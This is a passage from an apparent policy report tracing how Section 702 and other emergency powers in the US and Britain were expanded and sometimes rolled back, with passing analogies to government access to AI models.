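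The episode shows that lawyers inside the government can restrain a secret practice if they know about it and are prepared to quit. But the restraint did not last, and the same collection continued with the approval of the FISA Court. In July 2004 the administration persuaded the court to allow bulk collection of internet records, the part that had troubled the lawyers most, under another section of the 1978 act. In 2006 the court allowed the collection of phone records under Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act.

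The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the government's request. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that most of the program's leads had no connection to terrorism, and that many intelligence officials found it hard to name specific successes. Bush had renewed the program every few weeks for years, based on classified threat assessments.

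### How Congress made warrantless collection legal

After the disclosure, the administration asked the FISA Court to approve the program. In January 2007 a judge agreed that the government could decide which communications probably involved al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. In May, when the order came up for renewal, the court insisted on making that decision for each target. The administration told Congress that individual orders took too many staff and had created an "intelligence gap". Congress responded in August by passing the Protect America Act, which was set to expire after 180 days. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorize collection on people abroad for up to a year, as long as foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose", the standard that had replaced the wall.

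That act expired in February 2008, and in July Congress passed Section 702. The two officials write a certification that sets out how the government will choose foreign targets and how it will handle and search what it collects. The FISA Court reviews the certification once a year, and the agencies then pick the individual targets themselves. The government can order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. The 2008 law also protected companies from lawsuits over their help with the secret program.

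Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) describes Section 702 as a retroactive legalization of the wiretapping program. That is right about the companies that took part and roughly right about the method. But the secret program could single out people in the United States, while Section 702 allows only foreigners abroad as targets. The law that created Section 702 also required a court order to spy on an American overseas, which had previously needed only the attorney general's approval. Section 702 is broader in subject, however, because it covers foreign intelligence of any kind, while the secret program was supposed to be about terrorism.

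Technology might have led Congress to change the law even without the attacks. By 2008 a message between two foreigners often passed through American equipment, and for that reason alone the 1978 act could require a court order to collect it. *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead traces the law to the gap between foreign and domestic intelligence that the September 11 investigations exposed. Either pressure could have produced some kind of Section 702, but neither explains why the president acted first and Congress debated the matter nearly six years later, when the agencies already relied on the collection.

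Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and has renewed it three times. The renewals did not all push in one direction.

| Law | Ran until | Limits loosened | Limits tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | December 2012 | One yearly approval replaces an order for each target; legal protection for companies | Court order to target an American abroad |
| 2012 | December 2017 | None | None |
| 2018 | December 2023 | None of note | Court must approve search rules; general ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target |
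| 2024 | April 2026 | More companies must help; drug trafficking counts as foreign intelligence | That ban loses its exceptions; the FBI needs internal approval to search for Americans |

When the 2018 law was about to expire, Congress also used the annual defence bill to extend it to April 2024 without changing the rules (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024).

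The ban on collecting messages that only mention a target is evidence against a simple ratchet. The NSA had collected messages that were neither to nor from a target because they contained the target's email address. It stopped in 2017 after repeatedly breaking the court's rules, and Congress closed the remaining loopholes in 2024.

The 2024 law also widened the program to cover any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who testified to Congress in January, said the law reached a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. Supporters stress the law's reforms. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than fifty and point out that 71% of House Democrats voted for the law.

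The program also grew steadily. The government reported 89,138 targets in 2013 and 349,823 in 2025, almost four times as many. Part of this growth may come from more people using American email and cloud services. But a practice that began as an emergency response to al-Qaeda now covers cartels, spies, hackers and arms traffickers, which is one of the stronger signs of a ratchet.

### How the government came to search the data for Americans

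Section 702 bars the agencies from targeting Americans, but when a foreign target writes to an American, both sides of the exchange go into the database. Officials call this incidental collection. The 2008 law did not address whether an analyst could then search the database for the American's email address and read the results.

In 2008 the FISA Court approved rules that barred the NSA from searching the data for Americans, as the government itself had requested. In October 2011 the court approved new rules that let the agency search most of the data for Americans, subject to its internal procedures. The public learned of the change in 2013 from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The ban had limited only how the agency could use the data. No attack prompted the change, and Congress never voted on it. The change therefore supports Posner and Vermeule's point that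 power grows without emergencies, although this growth happened where nobody outside could object.

The FBI had more freedom from the start. It receives unprocessed data on only a small share of targets, about 3% in 2022, but it kept the data in systems that agents searched in their ordinary work. Until 2021, a search included the Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. Removing the wall helped make this possible, because the 1995 procedures would have kept agents on criminal cases away from raw intelligence intercepts.

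Lawyers disagree about whether such a search needs a warrant. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that it does not, because the government may read information it already lawfully holds. For example, FBI agents investigating tax fraud can get the suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service without a warrant. The paper adds that the FISA Court has held four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. But Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, cites a 2019 appeals court decision that treated a search as a separate event. In the same case, a federal judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI's warrantless searches had violated the amendment, though she did not exclude the evidence.

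The tax example works less well than CSIS suggests. After the Watergate scandal, Congress required federal investigators of most non-tax crimes to get a judge's order before seeing a person's tax returns, even though the government already has them. A legislature can therefore limit what one part of the government does with information that another part lawfully holds, and a firewall on guarded AI models would rest on the same idea.

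Congress tried a narrow version of this for Section 702 in 2018, when it required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of a search for an American in a criminal case unrelated to national security. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2023 that the FBI had never obtained such an order. In April 2024, an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead barred the FBI, with limited exceptions, from searching for Americans solely to investigate crime. This is close to the limit set in *In re Sealed Case*, and it still allows the FBI to search whenever it also has an intelligence reason.

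### What the compliance figures show

The FBI broke even the looser rules on a large scale. Between 2020 and early 2022 its staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. One batch of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FISA Court described "persistent and widespread violations". The government declassified the court's 2022 opinion in 2023, while Congress was considering renewal.

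The number of FBI searches for Americans then fell sharply, from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 5,518 in 2024, by the government's count. In 2025 there were 7,413, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which takes its figures from the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Office said the number had "slightly increased" from 2024, although the rise was 34%.

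The fall after 2021 was much larger and came without a warrant rule. In 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that agents had to choose to include Section 702 data, then required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The court's criticism and the approaching expiry date gave the bureau reason to comply. This drop is the best evidence in the Section 702 record that a use limit can recover.

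The 2021 total also includes about 1.9 million searches for possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking American infrastructure. Some people would call that protecting Americans, and others would call it reading their messages without a warrant. A firewall that allows an agency to use a model for "protection" would raise the same dispute, probably at a similar scale, since an agency that defends networks has to examine a lot of innocent traffic.

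The recent counts may also be too low, because they left out some searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes reports that the FISA Court had criticized the government for using filter tools. An analyst could run a broad search and then filter the results down to particular people, including Americans, without recording it as a search for them, so the rules on approval and auditing would not apply. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has said that its searches are more than 99% compliant according to the court. That figure does not address the criticism if it covers only logged searches. Goitein told Congress that the true number may be much higher because the FBI did not track all its searches. How many searches the filters hid is unknown outside the government.

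The filters gave analysts the same results as a search but weren't called searches, so analysts could get around the search rules without anyone repealing them. A firewall that restricts an agency's "use" of a model could fail in the same way. An agency might say that it was testing the model or checking it for tampering, while an analyst kept the model's output about a foreign network. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter in which advocacy groups opposing a quick renewal of Section 702 say that AI has made it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyze Americans' data in bulk. If they are right, any gap between what the rules call a "search" and what analysts do matters more now than it did in 2008.

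### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it to 12 June. The FISA Court had already approved the program for another year on 17 March, though it objected to the filter tools. The ruling is secret, so these details come from press reports and members of Congress.

The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew Section 702 for three years (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The bill would have required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every FBI search for an American each month, and would have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Seven Republicans helped block the debate (Bullis 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*).

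On 11 June the House rejected a short extension with no changes, by 198 votes to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Some Republicans wanted a warrant rule. Most Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of Section 702, compared giving Pulte the power to search for Americans to putting a machine gun in a small child's hands.

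The vote was therefore as much about who would hold the power as about the power itself. Supporters who regarded the program as vital let it lapse because they distrusted one appointee. Within hours, Trump announced that he would nominate someone else, Jay Clayton, as the permanent director, but the law still lapsed the next day. The sunset clause had given the opposition bargaining power, as advocates of such clauses intend, though the opposition used it to bargain over a nomination.

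Collection continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the 2008 law, as amended, orders already in force last until they expire, and that orders to companies stay binding and the companies stay protected from lawsuits. Himes warned that no court had tested this theory. In 2008, however, the FISA Court ruled on very similar wording in the expired Protect America Act and held that the government could still enforce its orders against a company. By most accounts, collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law ended. Clayton told a hearing in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of foreign communications collected.

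The lapse removed some protections because the repeal covered all of the 2008 act's surveillance rules, including the requirement for a court order to target an American abroad. A sunset clause that covers a power and its limits ends both, but here the transition rule kept existing orders under the power in force for months. Some orders under the Defense Production Act arguably outlived its 2025 lapse in the same way.

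The government also chooses when to ask the court for its yearly approval. If it gets approval shortly before the law expires, it can keep collecting for nearly a year without renewal by Congress. A sunset clause on an exception to a firewall would need to end all orders issued under the exception on the day the exception expires, or the agency could keep running the model under an old approval.

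In a letter on 6 June, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap. The 2001 program also rested on presidential authority, which Section 702 had replaced with a statute and yearly court review.

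### Secrecy and the December deadline

The law gave the government until 13 September to declassify the March ruling. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported later that month that the government had missed the deadline, and the ruling was still unpublished on 4 December. Supporters of renewal were citing the court's approval, but the public could not read the most recent court opinion on the subject to help judge whether the 2024 reforms had worked. Critics also could not challenge the opinion's reasoning, as they had with *Korematsu*.

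Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties began pressing for renewal before the new members arrived in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the intelligence committee, said that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to act by 9 December. Officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. If they are right, losing it would harm US intelligence, but the percentage does not show how much of that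 intelligence depends on searching for Americans without a warrant.

The plan was to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which was also how Congress extended the law in December 2023. Opponents objected that members would then have to accept the renewal or vote against the whole defence budget, with no separate vote on warrants. If the plan works, the sunset clause will have forced a vote without the debate that the clause was meant to produce.

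Congress had not voted on restoring Section 702 by 4 December. The day before, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a large bill to fund the government beyond 11 December, and he wanted to pass the defence bill with it. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that negotiators had not settled the text. The public dispute over the defence bill was mostly about the war with Iran, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades. If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the government will generally need an individual court order, with probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages it wants to collect inside the United States. It had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

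## Limits that were restored and what restored them

When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the surveillance continued under orders already in force. Some emergency powers have ended more completely. In 1952 President Truman returned the steel mills he had seized eight weeks earlier, during the Korean War, and Britons stopped having to carry the identity cards their government had introduced in 1939. In the 1970s Congress ended four national emergencies, the oldest of which had lasted 45 years, and required intelligence agencies to get court orders for wiretaps inside the United States. In 2015 the NSA had to stop collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

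### The steel mills

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. A federal wage board recommended a raise of 26 cents an hour, and the companies said they would pay it only if they could charge $12 a ton more for steel. Truman thought this was profiteering. The union called a strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills, with the companies' presidents staying on as managers. He said the troops in Korea needed the steel.

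Truman had other options. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 he could have asked a court to postpone the strike, but he had vetoed that act, and the union had already put off its walkout for three months. The Defense Production Act still gave him a requisition power, but the government's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. Truman relied instead on the inherent powers of his office, although Congress had voted down a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes.

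The steel companies' lawyers were at a judge's house within half an hour of Truman's broadcast announcing the seizure. Homer Baldridge, an assistant attorney general, then damaged the government's case by telling Judge David Pine that only elections and impeachment limited the president's power, and that courts could not review whether an emergency existed. Pine ruled against the seizure on 29 April. Devins and Fisher's *The Steel Seizure Case* describes polls that linked growing public disapproval to Pine's decision. The administration dropped Baldridge's argument, but too late. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, and he returned the mills that day.

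Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court, in an opinion that FindLaw reprints, that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. Robert Jackson, who had dissented in *Korematsu*, wrote a separate opinion that has had more influence. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, sorted presidential action into three categories:

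1. The president acts with the express or implied approval of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the president can rely only on his own powers but the inaction of Congress may invite him to act.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then at its weakest, because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject.

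Jackson put the seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to maintain the steel supply. The same reasoning would apply to a firewall. If Congress said nothing about what the NSA may do with a model it guards, a president who ordered the agency to run it would be in the zone of twilight. If Congress had forbidden it, he would have to argue that the Constitution put the matter beyond Congress's control.

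Jackson also explained why judges should not create a general emergency power. He suspected that the drafters of the Constitution had left one out because such powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend individual rights, and governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler used it to end those rights. Britain gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament had granted them and could dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them. He did not think judges could provide that control alone, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

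Devins and Fisher doubt that the circumstances of the steel seizure case will recur. If the case had come up in late 1950, when Congress and the public supported the war, judges might have found a way to avoid deciding it. By 1952 the war was a stalemate, and many people thought Truman had seized the mills to help a union. William Rehnquist, a law clerk at the Court that year and later chief justice, expected Truman to win and came to believe that public opinion had influenced the result. For the next fifty years, courts mostly avoided disputes over war powers.

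The strike resumed immediately after the ruling and lasted 53 days. *The Steel Case*, a law review article critical of the Court, describes a serious cut in defence and munitions production. Many industries had large stocks of steel, though, so the danger to the troops was probably smaller than Truman claimed. The strike ended soon after he threatened to seize the mills under the draft law, whose seizure clause is still in force. The ruling therefore took away the power Truman had claimed for himself but not those Congress had given him.

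According to *Life and Afterlife in the Steel Seizure Case*, a law review essay, members of Congress quoted Jackson's opinion in the debates before they passed the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted it in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had begun imposing them about a year earlier. Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that quoted Jackson, but six justices agreed on the result. In both the steel case and the tariff case, the businesses that sued knew what the government had done to them, whereas a developer would not know that an agency had secretly copied its model.

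### British identity cards

Parliament passed the National Registration Act on 5 September 1939, two days after Britain declared war on Germany. Everyone had to register and show an identity card to a police officer on demand. The government wanted the register for conscription, rationing and security. The act was to last until the government formally declared that the emergency that had prompted it was over.

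The war ended in 1945, but no minister made the declaration. Officials had found new uses for the register, and by 1950 some 39 government agencies were using it. Police routinely asked for the card when they stopped motorists.

In December 1950 Constable Harold Muckle stopped Harry Willcock, the manager of a dry-cleaning firm and a Liberal Party activist, for speeding in north London. Willcock refused to show his identity card or to bring it to a police station within two days. Local magistrates convicted him of the refusal but did not punish him for it. He appealed, arguing that the emergency was over.

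In June 1951, seven High Court judges upheld the conviction in *Willcock v Muckle*. Parliament had passed several emergency laws in 1939, each of which the government had to end separately, and it had not yet ended the one Willcock broke. The judges therefore declined to ask whether the emergency was over, though Justice Holmes had written in 1924 that a court may do so. But Lord Goddard, the lord chief justice, criticized the police for using a wartime security law for routine purposes, which he said turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers and made the public resent the police. He also approved of the magistrates' decision not to punish Willcock.

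Willcock tore up his card for the press outside the National Liberal Club and started a campaign against identity cards. Members of the British Housewives' League, which also opposed rationing, destroyed theirs outside Parliament. The Conservatives won the election of October 1951 with a promise to remove wartime controls. In February 1952 their health minister announced that people no longer had to carry the cards, and the act expired in May.

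The government abolished identity cards nearly seven years after the war and eight months after Goddard's remarks. Willcock was only partly responsible, since the new government wanted to save money and had other reasons to cut controls. But earlier ministers had found the cards convenient and kept them through six years of peace, and his case made the inconvenience to everyone else hard to ignore. Only the registration numbers survived, because the National Health Service kept using them. Food rationing continued without the cards until 1954.

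Parliament brought identity cards back in 2006, partly in response to the attacks of 2001 and 2005. Like the wartime cards, they did not become permanent. A new government abolished them in 2010, before most people had one, and the repealing act required officials to destroy the register.

### The Church Committee and the wiretapping law

Identity cards irritated the public every day, but the American practice of copying telegrams lasted thirty years because the public did not know about it. During the Second World War, military censors read the telegrams that entered and left the United States. In August 1945, as censorship was ending, army officers asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. The executives worried that this was illegal and asked for assurances, which Defence Secretary Forrestal gave them in 1947. The NSA took over the arrangement when Truman created the agency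 in 1952. By the early 1970s its analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read.

The SHAMROCK telegram program is the closest historical parallel to an agency that helps an AI developer and then takes the developer's models for its own use. Private companies cooperated during a war and continued afterwards, with no new law and no expiry date. Encouragingly, an AI developer would have more reason to refuse than the telegraph companies did, because it would be giving away its own product rather than its customers' messages.

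A series of disclosures ended the secrecy. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent them to newspapers, which led to the exposure of the FBI's program to disrupt political groups. The Watergate scandal then made the public much more willing to believe that officials had abused secret powers. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The following month the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies, and Senator Frank Church of Idaho led the investigation.

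The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and that the NSA had kept a watch list of American activists. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and had sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The committee found that every president since Franklin Roosevelt had authorized wiretaps without warrants. Roosevelt had loosened the limit on wiretapping in 1940 as an emergency measure against suspected spies and saboteurs, but later officials used warrantless wiretaps against journalists, political opponents and civil rights leaders.

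In 1972 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups it considered a threat, but it left open whether the same was true for foreign agents. Congress answered that question in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required an order from the new FISA Court. The act also made its procedures and the ordinary criminal wiretap law the only lawful ways to wiretap inside the country, and made violations a crime. The members of Congress who settled the final text wrote that they intended to apply Jackson's test, so that a president who ignored the act would be acting against the will of Congress.

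Many officials supported the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 because it replaced a power that had become legally risky with a more reliable one. After the scandals, agents and phone companies feared lawsuits, and court orders would protect them. Gerald Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, had backed an earlier version of the law.

The 1978 law left most spying from outside the United States to the president's own authority. For the surveillance it did cover, the government had to use only the law's procedures. That limit held until October 2001, when President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to bypass them. The limit was useful for the 23 years it lasted, but it failed in the next big emergency, even though Congress had written it with Jackson's test in mind.

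### The old emergencies and the lost veto

Senator Church also helped lead a committee, which began work in 1973, on the national emergencies that presidents had declared and never ended. Little's article for the History Channel's website lists four emergencies that the committee found still in effect: Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, Truman's of 1950 over Korea, and two that Nixon had declared. The committee's staff counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president or his officials extra powers in an emergency.

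Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in September 1976. After a two-year delay, it ended most of the powers that depended on earlier declarations. For new emergencies, the president had to name the laws he was using, and each emergency would end after a year unless he renewed it. Congress could also end an emergency at any time by majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

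A Supreme Court ruling in a deportation case ended that last safeguard. Immigration officials had agreed not to deport Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, but the House of Representatives voted to deport him under a law that let either house overrule such decisions. In June 1983, in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, the Court held that a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it.

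The House had voted alone in Chadha's case, but the Court's reasoning also covered votes by both houses that bypassed the president. In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, up from 218 and 51, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

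The change decided the outcome in 2019, after Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border so that he could spend more on a wall than Congress had approved. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* recounts that majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. Under the 1976 act as Congress originally wrote it, the emergency would have ended that March. Instead it lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in office in 2025.

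Annual renewal has not restrained presidents much either, because a renewal takes only a short notice. In November 2025 Trump renewed the emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter had declared in November 1979, the first listed in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Eye on Emergencies* (2021) counted 38 open emergencies in February 2021. By March 2026 The Preamble had counted at least 48, compared with the four that had alarmed the Senate. The Spokesman-Review (2025) reports an average of about seven new declarations per four-year term between 1981 and Trump's return. Trump declared 13 in his first term and had added eight more when WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* appeared.

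There are many of these emergencies, but most are undramatic. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they typically freeze the property of particular people and restrict their finances, and that many are long-running sanctions programs. Americans who have no dealings with the targets may never notice these emergencies. But the 2025 tariffs also rested on emergency declarations under the law normally used for sanctions, and they affected nearly everyone who bought imported goods.

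Congress has ended one emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. In early 2023 the House voted 229 to 197 to end it, the Senate agreed by 68 to 23, and Biden signed the resolution on 10 April. He had opposed it, but he already planned to end the emergency on 11 May, so the resolution ended it only about a month early. The episode shows that the process can work when a president does not strongly object. A separate public health emergency, declared under another law, ended on 11 May as planned. Congress extended some of the pandemic's exceptions, such as wider Medicare payment for remote medical appointments, through ordinary legislation.

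### Bulk phone records

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the government ask the FISA Court for an order to obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. In 2006 the court accepted that the records of millions of ordinary calls were all relevant, because some would turn out to matter and the NSA could not know in advance which. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said.

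An analyst could search the records only for a number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach 100 phones at the first step, 10,000 at the second and a million at the third. Analysts searched for fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, but even that many searches could reach a very large number of phones.

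On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, leaked by Edward Snowden and addressed to a branch of the phone company Verizon. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who had introduced the PATRIOT Act in the House, said that Congress had never meant to allow anything like it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The finding mattered because officials had first defended the program by saying that it stopped attacks.

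The leak also made a lawsuit possible, because the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer and could use the published order as evidence that the NSA had its records. A little over three months before the leak, the Supreme Court had dismissed the challenge to Section 702 because the people suing had no such evidence. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection, because the government's reading of "relevant" had no real limit. The judges did not order an immediate halt, since the section was due to expire in a few weeks.

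Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a last-minute extension, and Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress passed and President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which revived the section but banned its use for bulk collection. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask them for those connected to a particular number, now by no more than two steps. The bulk collection program stopped at the end of November.

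The NSA's new call-records program still collected a great deal. In 2016 the agency obtained 151 million call records, counting duplicates, from orders aimed at 42 targets. In 2018 it deleted every record it had obtained since 2015, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to have. It had shut the program down by early 2019, after spending about $100 million. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the power permanent. The House and Senate could not agree on a bill, partly because Trump distrusted the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act after the FBI had used it against a former adviser to his campaign. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020, in the first days of the pandemic emergency, and Congress has not revived it.

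The government can still use the expired section for investigations that began before it expired. It can also use an older, narrower power to get records from businesses such as hotels and car rental firms. Agencies can use subpoenas, collect records abroad or buy data from commercial brokers. When the NSA ended a similar program for email records in 2011, its own documents showed that it could meet much of the same need by collecting abroad and by using Section 702. The government probably still maps Americans' contacts, even though the phone program has ended.

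### Which reversals were complete

| Power taken | What turned opinion | Who ended it | Time in force | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of private steel mills | The claim of unlimited presidential power, made during an unpopular war | Supreme Court | 55 days, 1952 | Seizure powers that Congress had granted |
| Duty to carry an identity card | The Willcock case | A new government | Nearly 13 years, 1939–1952 | Registration numbers |
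| Wiretaps inside the country without a warrant | Press disclosures and the Church Committee | Congress | 38 years, 1940–1978 | Spying from abroad on the president's authority |
| Emergency powers from four old declarations | The Senate inquiry of 1973, after Vietnam and during Watergate | Congress | Up to 45 years, 1933–1978 | The power to declare and renew new emergencies |
| Bulk collection of phone records | The Snowden leak | An appeals court and Congress | 14 years, 2001–2015 | Other ways to obtain similar records |

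The steel and identity card reversals were close to complete. In each case the government stopped the practice and did not find another way to do it for decades. The four old emergency declarations ended completely, but the effort failed as a general reform. The wiretapping law and the end of bulk phone records each stopped one method, but the government could still learn much of the same information in other ways, sometimes with better safeguards.

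### The conditions that recur

Six conditions appear often enough in these cases to be worth checking in others. The next table shows where each one held.

| Condition | Steel mills | Identity cards | Wiretaps | Old emergencies | Phone records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public knew about the use | Yes | Yes | After 1971 | After 1973 | After 2013 |
| The crisis had visibly ended | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
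| An organized party bore the cost | Yes | Weakly | Partly | No | Yes |
| A court would hear the case | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| The limit returned if nobody acted | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| The government had a substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every case involved exposure and a substitute for the lost power. Truman could use Taft-Hartley, British officials had ration books and health service numbers, the FBI could apply to the FISA Court, and the NSA could ask the phone companies for particular records. Officials fight hardest to keep a power when they have no alternative, and legislators are reluctant to be blamed for the next attack. But a substitute can also let the old practice continue, as when officials escape the limit by buying the same information from a data broker with less scrutiny. A good substitute meets the need while keeping the limit, as an order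 from an independent court does.

Limits can be restored before a crisis ends, and they do not return automatically once it does. The steel companies won their case against Truman's seizure of their mills during the Korean War, and Congress banned the bulk collection of phone records while the Islamic State was carrying out attacks in Europe. Britain kept its wartime identity cards until 1952, years after the Second World War ended. Peace gave people a reason to object, but they still had to do so and make officials respond.

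The outcome when nobody acts seems to matter more. Truman could keep the mills only if Congress passed a law, and it did not. Supporters of bulk phone collection needed a renewal, and one senator could delay it past the deadline. Opponents of the border emergency had majorities in both houses and still lost, because the emergency continued unless they could override a veto.

Organized opponents helped most when they could also go to court. The steel companies could hire some of the country's best lawyers, and the ACLU had been preparing to challenge secret surveillance for years. Willcock lost his case and the appeals court in New York left the phone program running, but the judges' opinions still gave critics in politics an authority to cite. Posner and Vermeule are right that judges can tighten a rule after an emergency, but in these cases judges did so only when someone could show them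 what the government was doing.

### The cases that do not appear

These reversals are a biased sample because they were chosen for their outcome. A fairer test also includes cases where the same conditions were present but the limits were not restored. Section 702 is the hardest of these to explain. Snowden's leak exposed it at the same time as the phone program, the same groups opposed it, and it had an expiry date, yet Congress renewed it in 2018 and 2024. Courts reviewed it only in part. Officials could also make a much better case that it worked, and they rejected the obvious substitute, a warrant for searches about Americans, as too slow. The conditions therefore make restoration more likely but don't guarantee it, and the list of conditions should also include how useful the power is.

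Secret powers that were never exposed are a harder problem. Historians can study only exposed powers, so exposure is bound to look essential to ending them. Suppose a government runs 20 secret programs in an emergency, five become public, and four of those five end. The restoration rate in the public record is 80%. If only one of the other 15 ends, the true rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. If officials quietly close 12 of them, the true rate is 16 in 20, or 80%. Nobody outside the government can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

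The Church Committee found a few programs that had stopped before the public heard of them. In 1973 the chief postal inspector, William Cotter, told the CIA that he would no longer let it open mail unless someone higher up approved, and the agency ended the program. The same year the NSA ended its watch list after Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned whether it was legal. Both men worked outside the agency whose program they helped to stop, and both would have shared the blame for it. They acted at the height of Watergate and soon after the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling on wiretaps, when officials had unusually good reasons to fear prosecution.

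Nobody in a similar position challenged the telegram program. Forrestal had given the companies' executives assurances, the agency was receiving the messages, and the program continued until May 1975, after the Senate investigation had begun.

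## The rules on government help and government use of frontier models in 2026

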